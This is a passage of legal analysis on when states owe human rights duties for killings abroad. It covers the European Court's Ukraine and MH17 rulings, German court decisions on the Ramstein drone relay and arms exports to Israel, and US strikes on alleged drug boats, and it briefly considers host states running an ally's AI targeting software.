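Ukraine's main argument, which was new, was that a member state waging a war of aggression on another sets out to destroy the victim state's ability to protect its people's rights, and that this should itself establish jurisdiction. As a fallback, Ukraine argued for a generous reading of the test of authority and control over persons. It said that Russia's weapons were so sophisticated that systematic attacks on civilians gave Russia enough power over those civilians, and that in Mariupol Russian forces had controlled civilians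 before any soldier entered the city. Ukraine said it was not asking for a general cause-and-effect rule. Its complaint covered only civilian victims, not direct fighting between armed forces.

The Czech Republic, Lithuania and Poland supported the fallback, arguing that the Court should treat as free of chaos any attack that uses missile guidance or "other target-pointing technologies", and any attack far from the front line. Poland also proposed a new test based on the scale of the military action, its impact on civilians, and whether the attacker intended to take over another member state's territory.

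France and the United Kingdom condemned the invasion but opposed a wider rule on jurisdiction. France argued that the Court's cases on "proximity" concerned people whom state agents had beaten or killed at point-blank range outside any armed conflict. It said shelling and bombing were typical of armies fighting for control of an area, so the victims could not be within the attacker's jurisdiction. It made an exception for Flight MH17 because of its very particular facts.

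The British government was partly concerned that the Convention would cover everything its forces did on European soil if they had to defend a NATO ally or join a UN peacekeeping mission. It proposed that during active fighting a state should have personal jurisdiction only over detainees, people in premises its soldiers control, and people its soldiers abuse or execute at close quarters. Even an attack on an unlawful target would ordinarily fall outside this jurisdiction. Britain added that the Court could condemn most of Russia's conduct, including the murders in Bucha and the removal of children, without changing the law.

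Britain objected that if jurisdiction depended on whether an attack broke humanitarian law, the Court would have to decide that question before it knew whether it could hear the complaint. This objection seems strong against part of Ukraine's case, but it does not affect a rule under which force establishes jurisdiction whether or not it is lawful. Britain also denied that its approach would leave a legal gap, since humanitarian law would still apply and the International Criminal Court could try suspects. Poland replied that humanitarian law gives victims no complaint procedure comparable to the Convention's, and the International Criminal Court tries individuals, so neither gives a family a way to sue the state.

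Poland's argument about derogations was less convincing. Poland said the words "lawful acts of war" in Article 15 would be redundant if the Convention did not cover acts of war, but they would still apply to a war on a state's own territory. Ukraine had a better answer to the lack of derogations, arguing that a government might avoid filing one because it could look like an admission of jurisdiction. The Court relied on the lack of derogations in 2021, but not when it ruled on jurisdiction in 2025.

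### Planned attacks as authority and control

The Court ruled for Ukraine on 9 July 2025 without adopting a separate rule for wars of aggression. It said the invasion required it to "reflect anew" on its role. By March 2024, a UN commission of inquiry had counted more than 10,000 civilian deaths since February 2022, most of them caused by explosive weapons.

In *Georgia v. Russia (II)*, the judges had treated *Al-Skeini* and *Jaloud*, two cases about Iraq, as ordinary examples of soldiers with control over individuals. Now they put both cases in a separate category. They said that Britain and the Netherlands had taken on responsibility for security in parts of Iraq without having full effective control there, and that this wider responsibility gave their soldiers authority over the people they shot.

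The Court next found that Russia had planned and directed the operations in eastern Ukraine from the spring of 2014, and that their immediate purpose was to take and keep Ukrainian territory. The 2022 invasion continued and escalated the same strategy, and its long-term aim was to destroy Ukraine as an independent state. The Court held that such extensive and carefully planned attacks were "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos".

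The Court concluded from this that Russia had "assumed a degree of responsibility" for the people its attacks affected. Russia therefore exercised authority and control over them, even in places it did not hold. As in *Al-Skeini*, it owed them only the Convention rights relevant to their situation.

The result in the Ukrainian case is better than the 2021 result in the Georgian case, but the reasoning has several problems. "Chaos" referred to conditions where two armies were fighting in the Georgian case, but to how well the attacker had planned in the Ukrainian one. A carefully planned offensive can still produce chaos on the ground, and Russia could hardly have coordinated an army, an air force and a fleet against Georgia in 2008 without some planning.

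The Court also drew opposite conclusions from Russia's attempts to seize territory. In 2021 it mentioned the attempt to seize parts of Georgia as a reason why the shelling differed from cases in which it had found jurisdiction. In 2025 it treated the attempt to seize parts of Ukraine as a reason to find jurisdiction.

Finally, the comparison with Iraq is strained. British soldiers in Basra were policing the city, so it made sense to say that Britain had taken responsibility for people there. A missile crew firing at a city that its own side does not hold has not taken on any such role. The Court did not directly answer Britain's argument that an attempt to conquer territory is not an exercise of public power. Leggatt's argument that killing someone by force is itself a form of control would have led more simply to the same result. The Court again did not adopt it, perhaps because it would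 also have covered a single air strike.

The practical obstacles of 2021 also remained, with far more victims and much more evidence in Ukraine than in Georgia. But the Court could use the findings of international investigators, and Russia was no longer there to dispute them. Nakashidze notes that the judges did not mention their earlier demand for a new legal basis and proceeded as if they no longer needed one.

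### Flight MH17 and mistaken targets

Once a killing falls within a state's jurisdiction, the Court has to decide whether it was lawful, but the text of the Convention offers little guidance for wartime. Article 2 permits lethal force only when it is absolutely necessary to defend someone from unlawful violence, make an arrest, prevent an escape or put down a riot. None of these describes an ordinary attack on enemy soldiers, or the death of a civilian near a legitimate target.

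In 2021 the Court cited the existence of humanitarian law as one reason not to rule on the fighting. In 2025 it held that humanitarian law never completely replaces the Convention, even in war. The Court would use humanitarian law to interpret Convention rights and, where necessary, would decide for itself whether a state had complied with that law.

On 17 July 2014 a missile brought down Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, killing all 298 people on board. Jurisdiction was simpler to establish than for the bombardments, because both the launch and the crash took place in separatist territory that Russia effectively controlled. The Court also did not need to establish whether a Russian soldier or a separatist had fired the missile, because the separatists depended so completely on Russia that their acts counted as Russia's own.

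The weapon was a Buk launcher, a vehicle that carries missiles and its own radar. It normally works with ten other vehicles, including a command post and a separate radar for finding targets. The Dutch government explained that a launcher used alone can recognise only its own side's military aircraft. It labels those "friend" and everything else, including airliners, "foe".

A Dutch criminal court had found that the crew fired deliberately but probably thought they were aiming at a military aircraft, and the European Court accepted this. Humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets and to take all feasible precautions, including checking what the target is. Some lawyers think an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has still broken the rule of distinction, while others think he lacked the necessary intent.

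The Court did not settle the dispute, because it did not think Russia had shown an honest and reasonable mistake. It said that whether those in charge had done everything feasible to verify the target was "an important consideration". Khachatryan (2025), in *The Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia*, overstates the Court's position as a rule that feasible precautions decide the matter. The passage he cites summarises an argument made by the Human Rights Law Centre, an intervener.

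The Court was firmer about the equipment, finding that using the launcher alone, with no other means of accurately identifying aircraft, breached the rule of distinction. It also found that the rule on precautions required further checks. Only Russia knew whether anyone had made such checks, and it refused to say, so the Court inferred that nobody had. It therefore found that the attack was indiscriminate and violated the right to life.

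Russia had also breached its duty to protect life before the missile was fired. Its authorities knew, or should have known, that they were placing a launcher that could not recognise airliners under a route airliners still used. They could have closed the nearby Russian airspace, had air traffic controllers advise the airliner's crew, told Ukraine about the launcher or warned airlines. The Court regarded such steps as the very minimum. This part of the ruling matters beyond air defence because it makes a state answerable for deploying a weapon with a known blind spot, even if the weapon's operators sincerely believe what the equipment shows.

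The Court left open whether an attack violates Article 2 if it complies with humanitarian law but serves none of the purposes listed in that article. For the bombardments, as Nakashidze explains, the Court considered only attacks that Ukraine said were unlawful under humanitarian law, and Russia was not there to dispute this. A state that kills civilians in a proportionate attack on an arms depot, without having filed a derogation, therefore does not know how the Court would judge the attack. The Human Rights Law Centre suggested reading an exception for lawful acts of war into Article 2. The ICCPR largely avoids this problem because it forbids only *arbitrary* killing.

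### Would a single strike be enough?

Khachatryan reads the 2025 judgment broadly, to mean that a state that launches and directs "sustained, organized attacks" brings the victims within its jurisdiction. But he leaves out Russia's attempt to take territory, which the Court mentioned repeatedly.

The scale of the attacks alone probably does not explain the result. The judgment covers attacks from 2014 to 2022, including years in which the front line barely moved, and the Court did not exclude the smaller ones. However, Ukraine had complained of an "administrative practice", a repeated pattern of violations that the authorities tolerate, so the Court did not need to decide how to treat an isolated attack.

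Planning an attack cannot be enough to establish jurisdiction either, unless the Court meant to abandon *Banković*, because NATO had planned its attack too. Yet in 2025 the Court described *Banković* as a case about a single air strike and repeated, without criticism, that the decision had excluded jurisdiction over an "instantaneous" act abroad.

That leaves the attempt to take territory as the clearest difference between Belgrade and Kharkiv. If the rule requires such an attempt, Britain obtained much of the protection it wanted, because forces that help an ally hold its own land are not trying to take it. But a state that bombed a neighbour for months only to punish it would then owe the victims nothing under this rule, and it is hard to see why their right to life should depend on whether the attacker wants territory.

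A single strike on a chosen individual might instead fall under *Carter*, which concerned a poisoning in London. In 2025 the Court kept "proximate targeting" on its list of ways a state can acquire jurisdiction, but it did not explain what "proximate" requires. It is therefore unclear whether the term covers a missile operator who identifies his victim as precisely as the poisoners did, but from hundreds of kilometres away.

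The Court had an opportunity to say more in the *Case of Storimans-Verhulst and Others v. Russia* (2025). On the morning of 12 August 2008, the last day of the Georgian war, a missile hit the main square in Gori, killing Stan Storimans, a Dutch photojournalist, and seriously injuring two colleagues. Dutch investigators identified the missile as an Iskander carrying cluster munitions, a type that only Russia possessed, and reported that the Georgian army had already left the town. The Dutch government argued that there had been no chaos in Gori or at the launch site, which it said must have been in Russia. It asked the Court to consider the strike itself, not just the date.

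In October 2025 seven judges unanimously declined to apply the findings about Ukraine to the attack on Gori. They said that those findings rested on evidence from a different conflict, and that the Court had already considered the attack in 2021. Three of the seven had helped decide the Ukrainian case three months earlier, so they can hardly have overlooked its implications. However, the seven judges found that Russia had failed to investigate, and awarded €10,000 jointly to the photographer's family and €10,000 to each of his injured colleagues. The judgment became final in January 2026.

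The outcome does not establish that the Court has rejected jurisdiction over every single strike, because a panel of seven was unlikely to overturn a Grand Chamber ruling on the same war and the same attack. Still, it is discouraging for victims elsewhere, because a guided missile aimed at a town without defenders is about as far from a chaotic battle as a wartime attack can be. If planning and precision were enough for jurisdiction, Storimans should have been within Russia's jurisdiction.

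Other cases may clarify the rule. The Ukrainian Helsinki Human Rights Union reported after the July judgment that three more cases by Ukraine against Russia were pending, along with about 9,500 individual applications. Khachatryan expects the judgment to also influence the litigation between Armenia and Azerbaijan. The practical benefit for Ukrainians may be small. The Court has no power over attacks after 16 September 2022, and the Ukrainian Legal Advisory Group observes in its *Analysis of the ECtHR Judgment in Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025) that enforcement depends entirely on Russia's willingness to cooperate.

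A state that relies on software to produce targets would struggle to use the 2021 defence of chaos. Before the software can recommend anyone, officials must gather data, decide what counts as a match and arrange for someone to approve the results. They repeat this for target after target. The force is planned and repeated even when the fighting around the victims is confused, so it fits the Court's reasoning about Ukraine better than its reasoning about Georgia. But the attacks on Ukraine were also part of an attempt to take territory, and a state can use such software without that aim.

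## American drone strikes in Yemen relayed through Germany

On 29 August 2012 an American drone strike killed five people in Khashamer, a village in Yemen's Hadramaut province. They were a Muslim cleric, a policeman and three suspected members of al-Qaida, according to *Schutzpflicht der Bundesrepublik Deutschland gegenüber im Ausland lebenden Ausländern* (2025), a case note from the German legal publisher Alpmann Schmidt. Two of the dead belonged to the bin Ali Jaber family.

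Relatives sued the United States, but in February 2016 a court in the District of Columbia dismissed the case without examining whether the strike was lawful. It held that the case raised a "political question", one that judges leave to the elected branches of government. By then, members of the family had also sued Germany, which had neither fired the missile nor chosen the target. They argued that Germany had to protect them from further strikes because American drones over Yemen depended on the US air base at Ramstein, in south-west Germany.

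### How the relay works

German Practice in International Law's *Federal Administrative Court rules that the United States may continue to use* (2021) summarises the plaintiffs' account of the system. The drones usually took off from Djibouti, while their pilots were in the United States. A pilot's commands travelled by fibre-optic cable to Ramstein, where a satellite relay station sent them on to the drone. Data from the drone came back the same way. The curvature of the earth prevents a single satellite from linking the United States with a drone over Yemen, so the signal needs a station in between.

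American forces told the German defence ministry in April 2010 and again in November 2011 that they planned to build the station and would use it to control armed drones. In December 2011 the ministry replied that it had no objections.

Germany argued that it had "repeatedly obtained assurances" that nobody launched, controlled or commanded drone missions from Germany. *Top German Court Allows US Air Base Facility to Support Drone Attacks* (2025), a dpa news agency report, includes a reply from Andreas Schüller of the European Center for Constitutional and Human Rights (ECCHR), the Berlin legal organisation that supported the plaintiffs, who said that all the data to and from the drones passed through Ramstein. Both statements can be true, since a relay passes on commands without issuing any. The German courts had to decide whether passing them on was enough to give Germany a human rights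 duty.

### Two German courts disagree

The plaintiffs relied on the right to life in Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which has no clause limiting its protection to people within the state's jurisdiction. They invoked the duty to protect because the harm came from another state. The administrative court in Cologne dismissed their claim in 2015, but the Higher Administrative Court in Münster partly upheld it on 19 March 2019. Rešlová's *Germany, Germany's Duty of Protection Regarding US Drone Strikes in Yemen* reproduces English translations of the Münster ruling and the judgment that reversed it.

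The Münster judges refused to order Germany to stop the use of Ramstein. They did order it to make sure that American strikes in the plaintiffs' region that relied on facilities in Germany complied with international law, and to press for compliance if necessary. They treated the legality of the strikes as a legal question they had to decide, whereas the American court had treated it as a political one.

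The judges found that the strikes were not unlawful in general, because Yemen's government had consented to them and an armed conflict with al-Qaida's Yemeni branch was under way. But they had doubts about whom the United States attacked. Following the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), they held that a member of an armed group is a legitimate target if fighting is his continuing role in the group. Supporters who do not fight are civilians, as are fighters who have left for good. The judges found that the United States was not drawing this distinction carefully enough, "and not just in isolated cases". On the duty to investigate, they noted that the German government's representatives had no reliable information on whether the United States had carried out or allowed independent inquiries into suspicious strikes.

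The Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig reversed the ruling on 25 November 2020. It accepted that Germany can have a duty to protect foreigners abroad, but only if something with "a relevant decision-making character" happens in Germany. A "purely technical transmission process" was not enough. The court also required past violations that gave concrete grounds to expect more, because a duty based on mere suspicion would make Germany responsible for almost anything that happens abroad.

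The court left open whether the connection to Germany existed. It said the connection might exist if staff or equipment at Ramstein also *evaluated* information, which the Münster court had not investigated. Instead of sending the case back, it held that Germany had in any event done enough by consulting the Americans and obtaining their assurance. In its view, a government breaches the duty only if it does nothing or takes measures that are obviously unsuitable or inadequate.

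The distinction between deciding on a strike and transmitting data for it makes sense for assigning blame, but less sense for a duty to protect, which depends on what a state can prevent. If the drones cannot fly without the relay, the host state has a way to prevent unlawful strikes even if nobody at the relay makes decisions. The Leipzig judges had better reason to worry about how widely such a duty would apply, since armed forces routinely use cables, satellites and bases in countries that take no part in their operations.

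### The two-part test of 2025

Two of the plaintiffs, nephews of the dead cleric, took the case to the Federal Constitutional Court, which ruled on 15 July 2025. The court had already held in 2020, in a case about foreign intelligence, that German authorities must respect the basic rights of foreigners abroad. It now had to decide whether the authorities must also protect foreigners abroad from another state.

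The court held that they sometimes must. Germany has a general mandate to uphold basic human rights and the core rules of humanitarian law, including in matters that extend abroad. No individual can sue on the strength of this mandate alone. It becomes a concrete duty to protect people from another state, which they can enforce in court, under two conditions:

- The danger must have a sufficient connection to German state authority.
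- There must be a serious risk that the other state will *systematically* violate the rules of humanitarian law or human rights law that protect life.

The connection requires a specific contribution "of some weight" by German authorities, which judges assess from all the circumstances. Tolerating another state's conduct can count. The court thought a decision taken on German soil was probably not essential, so it moved away from the Leipzig test. Frau and Brunner (2026) remark in *Drohneneinsatz Ramstein* that the phrase "of some weight" settles nothing by itself, and they are right that two judges could easily apply it differently.

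The second condition can be met before any systematic violations have happened, which was again more generous to claimants than the Leipzig court's approach. But there must be weighty indications that make such violations a serious fear and not just a possibility. Findings by international courts or reports by human rights organisations can provide these indications, but isolated violations are not enough.

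Reports of the judgment differed on whether Germany had the necessary connection to the strikes. ECCHR titled its statement *No responsibility, no consequences* (2025), while the German broadcaster DW headlined its report *US drone war: Berlin not absolved of all responsibility* (2025). According to osna.fm's *Germany Dismisses Key Drone Surveillance Legal Challenge*, the court expressly left open whether Germany was responsible. Alpmann Schmidt read the judgment as finding a sufficient connection, as did Frau and Brunner.

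In paragraph 118 of the judgment, the court says that the circumstances "appear suited" to establishing a special German responsibility, greater than that of other states. The relay was necessary for the drones and stood on German soil, so Germany could influence the danger. The Americans had also built it specifically for such missions, with the German government's knowledge. This strongly indicates how the court would rule on the connection, but "appear suited" is more tentative than a finding. The outcome did not depend on this question, because the claim failed on the second condition.

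Unlike most jurisdiction tests in human rights treaties, the German court's first condition concerns how closely the danger was connected to Germany. Germany had no power over Khashamer, and it would be hard to argue that it controlled anyone there, so the nephews would probably have failed both the area test and the person test. The first condition resembles the Human Rights Committee's impact test, except that the impact test does not require the harm to be part of a systematic pattern.

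### Why the nephews lost

The dispute about the second condition was mostly about who counts as a fighter. The United States considers anyone who belongs to an armed group, formally or by function, a legitimate target, reasoning that members share the group's hostile intent. The ICRC's definition is narrower. The Constitutional Court held that the American view was *vertretbar*, meaning a lawyer could reasonably defend it, and that the German government's assessment of that view was reasonable too. It did not choose between the two definitions.

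In Münster, it had helped the nephews to show that the American definition of a target was probably too wide, but in the Constitutional Court they had to show that it was indefensible, and the government responsible for protecting them had a say in whether it was. Ermert, in *Ramstein landmark ruling*, quotes the court as explaining that the constitution gives the authorities in charge of foreign and security policy wide discretion, so judges must give considerable weight to their legal views as long as those views are defensible. The court also treated Germany's ability to form alliances as a constitutional interest, and spoke of a fundamental trust between allies in the legality of each other's actions.

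The number of civilian deaths did not change the result. Ermert cites an estimate by the New America Foundation, a Washington think tank, of up to 1,800 deaths in the drone war in Yemen, including up to 150 civilians. The court said that even a high number of civilian casualties could not by itself establish a serious risk of systematic violations. That is legally correct, because humanitarian law compares each attack's expected civilian harm with its expected military advantage, and neither can be determined from a total death toll. But the people who could make that comparison work for the American armed forces, which critics have long accused of secrecy about civilian deaths and how they choose targets. Six days before the ruling, the European Court of Human Rights had drawn conclusions against Russia from its silence about Flight MH17. When allies trust each other, gaps in the evidence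 instead favour the attacker.

There is a respectable case for deference. The Leipzig judges had explained that most international disputes never reach a court that can settle them, so a state's own legal position carries more weight internationally than a litigant's does in a domestic court. Frau and Brunner, who praise the court's handling of humanitarian law, find it unsurprising that judges give a NATO ally the benefit of the doubt. They argue that Germany broadly knows, partly from joint exercises, how the American military makes decisions. This knowledge is reasonable evidence of how Americans fight alongside Germans, but weaker evidence of how they choose targets in a campaign that Germany takes no part in. Frau and Brunner add that it remains to be seen whether the current American administration will change the assessment.

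Other lawyers were less satisfied. Alpmann Schmidt's commentator wrote that the nephews had received "stones instead of bread", and Verfassungsblog's *Keine Sache der Exekutive* (2025) criticises the court for missing a chance to strengthen the duty by letting judges fully review the government's views on international law. The nephews, Ahmed and Khaled bin Ali Jaber, called the ruling "dangerous and shocking". Schüller thought it left "the door open for future cases".

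The court also did not decide whether diplomatic talks and a general American promise to obey the law would have fulfilled a concrete duty, because it found that Germany had none. The Leipzig court had been willing to accept such a promise unless it rested on an indefensible legal view or was demonstrably contrary to the facts. It is unclear whether that generous standard still applies.

### German arms for Israel

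The next important case came less than seven months later. Abdalrahman J., a Palestinian from Gaza, challenged the German licences for exporting tank parts to Israel. Israeli attacks had killed his wife Nour, who was a human rights lawyer, as well as his infant daughter Kinzi and many other relatives. Renk, a Bavarian company, makes the transmissions for Israel's Merkava tanks, and Abdalrahman J. presented evidence that such tanks had attacked places a few kilometres from where his family was sheltering.

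On 3 February 2026 three judges of the Federal Constitutional Court declined to take up his complaint. All three had helped decide the Ramstein case, and they cited that judgment at length. They held that German export law does not give people abroad a right to challenge a licence. The parties to the licensing procedure are the authority and the manufacturer, not the people whom the weapons may endanger. In the judges' view, Germany had already met its general mandate by passing laws that control arms exports. They also referred to the government's diplomatic talks, humanitarian aid and assurances from Israel.

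So the court never applied the two-part test to the exports. Lilian Löwenbrück and Alina Pucko are lawyers at ECCHR, which also supported this complaint. In Völkerrechtsblog's *Discretion Without Limits* (2026), they argue that both conditions obviously held, because only Germany could supply the parts and the risk of systematic violations had already materialised in Gaza. By their figures, Germany licensed more than €606 million in arms exports to Israel between October 2023 and December 2025.

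They also accuse the court of circular reasoning, which seems their best point. Whether Mr J. could sue depended partly on whether Germany owed him a duty, yet the judges turned him away without deciding that question. In the Ramstein case, the possibility of a duty had been enough for the court to consider the complaint in full. A possible defence of the difference is that parliament had written detailed rules for arms exports, whereas no comparable licensing procedure governed the relay. But the existence of rules does not show that officials apply them, and outsiders know little about how Germany grants export licences.

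The evidence for the second condition was arguably stronger than in the Ramstein case. In June 2025 the EU's diplomatic service reported indications that Israel had violated human rights during its offensive, according to the text of the decision published by Omnilex (2026). The judges again mentioned Germany's ability to form alliances, which surprised Frau and Brunner because Israel is neither a NATO member nor Germany's ally under any bilateral treaty. If the benefit of the doubt extends to close partners in general, few of the states that Germany helps militarily will fall outside it.

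### Hosting another state's AI systems

The two decisions concerned a satellite relay and tank parts, so applying them to AI requires inference. For example, an ally might run software that recommends people to attack, with some of the necessary computing done in Germany.

The connection would be easiest to establish for a data centre that the ally built in Germany for this purpose after telling the government. This would closely match the facts that impressed the court in 2025, and it might even satisfy the stricter Leipzig test of 2020. The Leipzig judges had said that evaluating information at Ramstein might create the necessary connection. Software that ranks people as possible targets does evaluate information, whereas a relay only carries commands. It would be hard to call such a ranking "purely technical" when an officer usually approves it.

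A commercial data centre that rents out computing power is a harder case, because nobody built it for military use and the government may not know what a foreign customer runs there. Frau and Brunner point to a 2021 ruling in which the same court found that a general mandate to protect computer users becomes a concrete duty once the state learns of a security flaw. By analogy, credible reports that a data centre supports unlawful strikes might oblige the government at least to ask questions.

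Computing is also easier to move than a relay. The court stressed that the station at Ramstein was necessary and that Germany could therefore influence the danger. If an ally can switch its software to servers in another country overnight, a German refusal would barely hinder it. It is unclear whether this weakens Germany's connection to the strikes. Germany could prevent less, but it would still be contributing to every strike that its servers had supported.

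A company that trains a model in Germany and sends the finished model abroad looks more like Renk than Ramstein, since nothing on German soil takes part in the later attack. If the export requires a licence, the 2026 decision suggests that victims could not challenge that licence. If no licensing law covers the model, the court's main reason for turning Mr J. away would not apply, because there would be no protective framework to rely on. A victim might then have a better chance of a hearing over an unregulated model than over a licensed one.

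The second condition would probably defeat most claims. A single strike on someone the software had mistaken for a fighter would count as an isolated case. However, software applies the same method to everyone it assesses, so a fault in the method can produce the same mistake many times, and those repeated mistakes might count as a systematic violation.

Much would depend on why the software flagged people as targets. If the ally had told its engineers to treat anyone who belongs to an armed group as a target, the software would be applying the legal view that the court found defensible in 2025. If it flagged shopkeepers because fighters often telephoned them, and nobody checked, the ally could hardly call that a legal view. The problem would concern facts and precautions, which the court's deference to defensible legal opinions would not cover, although the court's trust in allies might.

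Victims would rarely be able to prove such a fault, because they would not know how often the software was wrong or how long officers spent checking its results. A host government could ask for both figures before agreeing to provide the servers. The 2025 judgment does not clearly require it to ask, and under the Leipzig standard of 2020 a general promise to obey the law would normally have been enough. Other host states may have even weaker duties, because the two-part test comes from the German constitution and binds only German authorities.

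## American strikes on boats in the Caribbean and the Pacific

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat in international waters off Venezuela, killing 11 people. President Trump posted a video of the strike and described the targets as "narco terrorists" from Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that the United States had designated a terrorist organisation, according to Just Security's *The United States’ Dirty War on “Narco Terrorism”*. The strike was the first in a campaign that the Pentagon later named Operation Southern Spear.

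UN human rights experts Saul, Tidball-Binz and colleagues (2026), in *United States*, reported a first-year toll of at least 68 vessels and 223 deaths. *The U.S. Has Killed 227 Civilians in Boat Strikes* (Turse, 2026) gives a slightly higher death toll for the same year. The campaign has continued since, and a strike on 30 November 2026 killed six people (Ceder, 2026, *US kills 6 in alleged drug boat strike as legal concerns persist*). The next day, Rios, Schmitz and Stiles (2026), in *US military strikes on alleged drug vessels have killed at least 249*, counted at least 249 dead and 81 vessels destroyed.

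*Killing Spree*, by Isacson and Walsh (2026) of the Washington Office on Latin America, gives the most detailed breakdown, based on the military's announcements up to 14 July 2026. Of 63 attacks, 44 were in the eastern Pacific and 17 in the Caribbean. Twenty-eight people survived the first explosion. American forces killed two of them in a second strike on 2 September, 23 were never recovered, and rescuers picked up three, who went home and face no charges there. The announcements may be incomplete. Southern Command, which runs the operation, told the Pentagon's inspector general in April 2026 that it could not release a full account of its strikes.

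### The impact test in General Comment 36

The high seas belong to no state, so the area test does not help the families of the dead. The crews were also not in custody when they died, so the impact test fits these facts better.

The Human Rights Committee set out the test in paragraph 63 of General Comment 36 (2018), a non-binding commentary on the right to life in the ICCPR. Under this test, a state has jurisdiction over everyone whose enjoyment of the right to life is under its power or effective control. This includes people outside any territory the state controls, if its "military or other activities" affect their right to life in a "direct and reasonably foreseeable manner". The state must control the person's enjoyment of the right to life, but need not control the territory or the person. A pilot aiming at a fishing boat, for example, controls whether the fisherman lives, even though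 he does not control the sea or the fisherman's movements.

Paragraph 22, which lawyers often cite alongside paragraph 63, mainly requires states to pass laws and take other measures so that activities on their own territory, including those of companies, respect the right to life of people abroad. It might cover, for example, a contractor in Virginia that analysed the video used to choose the boat, while paragraph 63 would cover the missile strike itself.

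The Committee did not define "direct" or "reasonably foreseeable", but an earlier case gives some guidance. In *Munaf v. Romania* (2009), a man had left the Romanian embassy in Baghdad with soldiers of the multinational force, and an Iraqi court later sentenced him to death. The Committee said that a state can be responsible as a link in the causal chain behind a violation elsewhere, but only if the violation was a "necessary and foreseeable consequence" of what the state did, judged by what it knew at the time. Romania had not known enough to meet this test. By 2018 the Committee no longer required the consequence to be "necessary", which made it easier to hold a state responsible. However, "direct" still seems to exclude harm that depends on other people's later decisions.

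A missile aimed at an occupied boat easily meets both conditions. After the launch, the deaths require no decision by anyone else, and they are the expected result. The attacker's mistake about who is on board does not matter, since whoever is there will probably die. But the test covers only the right to life, so a coastal family that stops fishing for fear of the strikes would still be outside American jurisdiction.

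Paragraph 63 also requires states to protect people in distress at sea, in line with their rescue obligations, and the Committee later used similar reasoning in a decision about a shipwreck in the Mediterranean. This duty may matter for the 23 survivors whom nobody recovered. Isacson and Walsh cite a report that eight people jumped overboard during a strike on 30 December 2025, and that almost two days passed before a Coast Guard plane set out for the area.

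Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, applied the test to the campaign in *Human rights situation in extraterritorial security operations* (Saul, 2026), a submission to the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights in March 2026. He covered jurisdiction in one paragraph, citing paragraphs 22 and 63 and adding that the duty to respect life applies on the high seas as well as in foreign territory.

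Most of Saul's argument is about whether the killings were lawful. Under human rights law, state agents may use potentially lethal force only as a last resort against an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The United States had not claimed that anyone on the boats posed such a threat, and its secretary of state had indicated that American forces could have intercepted the first boat but chose to destroy it. Saul argued that drugs on a boat are not themselves an imminent threat to life, because an overdose depends on later decisions by dealers and users. He also argued that the United States must independently investigate the deaths, including the responsibility of the president and the defence secretary.

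Saul returned to the subject in a September 2026 briefing note, *Killing “narco-terrorists” at sea* (Saul, 2026). He concluded that the strikes were serial extrajudicial killings and might amount to crimes against humanity. His conclusions on lawfulness are well supported, but in his single paragraph on jurisdiction he assumes a reading of the Covenant that the United States has rejected for decades.

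### The American view of the Covenant

The United States still reads the ICCPR as covering only people on its own territory, which would exclude everyone its forces kill on the high seas.

The drafting history gives this reading some support. In 1950 Eleanor Roosevelt, who negotiated for the United States, pressed for the words "within its territory" because her government did not want to have to guarantee Covenant rights in occupied Germany, Austria and Japan. Conrad Harper, the State Department's legal adviser, told the Human Rights Committee in 1995 that the Covenant had no effect outside American territory. Later administrations of both parties kept to that position, and in 2017 the United States objected to the draft of General Comment 36. Because the United States has been this consistent, it can fairly complain when a committee whose views do not bind it expands what it agreed to in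 1992.

In October 2010 Harold Koh, one of Harper's successors as legal adviser, disagreed with him in an internal opinion of more than 50 pages on the geographic scope of the Covenant. Koh concluded that neither the text nor the drafting history required the 1995 position, and that that position was hard to reconcile with the treaty's purpose. He distinguished between the two verbs in Article 2(1). In his view, the duty to *ensure* rights, which may require laws, courts and police, is limited to people who are both on a state's territory and subject to its jurisdiction. The duty to *respect* rights also applies abroad, wherever a state exercises authority or effective control over the person or the situation. This reading accounts for Roosevelt's worry about having to govern Germany according to the Covenant, without implying that she wanted American forces to be free to kill people there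 arbitrarily.

The Obama administration did not adopt the opinion. The *New York Times* published it in March 2014, and American officials told the Committee that same month that their position had not changed. The opinion is evidence that the official reading is open to doubt even within the government, but it does not settle whether human rights duties apply to the boat strikes, because Koh required authority or effective control, not just a foreseeable impact. A lawyer who agreed with the whole opinion could still argue that firing at a boat is not control over its crew, much as British government lawyers argued about shootings in Iraq.

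The reply is stronger at sea than it was in Basra, because there was no battle around the boats and, on the government's own account, American forces had been able to stop at least one of them. A navy that can choose between arresting a crew and killing it has great power over that crew. The European Court's rule on planned attacks would be a less certain basis for human rights duties, because the United States was not trying to take territory.

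Saul also relied on customary international law, which likewise prohibits arbitrary killing and binds states whatever treaties they join. A customary rule has no jurisdiction clause, so the argument about the word "and" in the Covenant does not arise. The families would still need a court willing to apply the rule.

### Is there an armed conflict?

The second American argument is that humanitarian law governs the strikes. On 2 October 2025, President Trump notified Congress that the United States was in a "non-international armed conflict" with unnamed drug cartels, and eight days later his administration told the UN Security Council the same thing, as the ACLU's *Request for Thematic Hearing on the Legality of U.S. Lethal Strikes* (2025) records. The legal reasoning is in a Justice Department memo that remains secret. Isacson and Walsh date it to 5 September 2025, three days after the first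 strike.

If there were such a conflict, humanitarian law would determine which killings were arbitrary, but not whether the crews were within American jurisdiction.

Saul conceded to the government that a criminal organisation can be a party to an armed conflict, whether its motive is profit or politics. But the violence must be intense enough and the group organised enough, and he thought both conditions were plainly unmet. The cartels were not fighting American forces, and one side's attacks on boats cannot create a conflict by themselves. Opinio Juris' *War on Drugs at Sea* (2026) also argues that repeated force by one side is no substitute for hostilities between two. Ecuador's Constitutional Court has reached a similar conclusion about its own government's declaration in January 2024 that it was in an armed conflict with 22 criminal groups.

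The administration also maintains that what it calls an armed conflict does not amount to "hostilities", which would require the consent of Congress under American war powers law. The two claims are not strictly contradictory, because "armed conflict" and "hostilities" come from different bodies of law. However, officials reportedly reasoned that the strikes put American personnel in little danger, and such limited danger is a good reason to doubt that there is an armed conflict.

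Most of the strikes would be hard to justify even in a real armed conflict. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Saul argued that carrying drugs is not direct participation, even if the proceeds pay for weapons. The United States takes a wider view of which economic targets a state may attack, but he found that other states do not generally accept it. Isacson and Walsh add that the Pentagon reportedly does not know the identities of many of the people it kills and treats everyone on board as at least an "affiliate" of a terrorist organisation. Some of those killed may have been passengers, migrants or fishermen.

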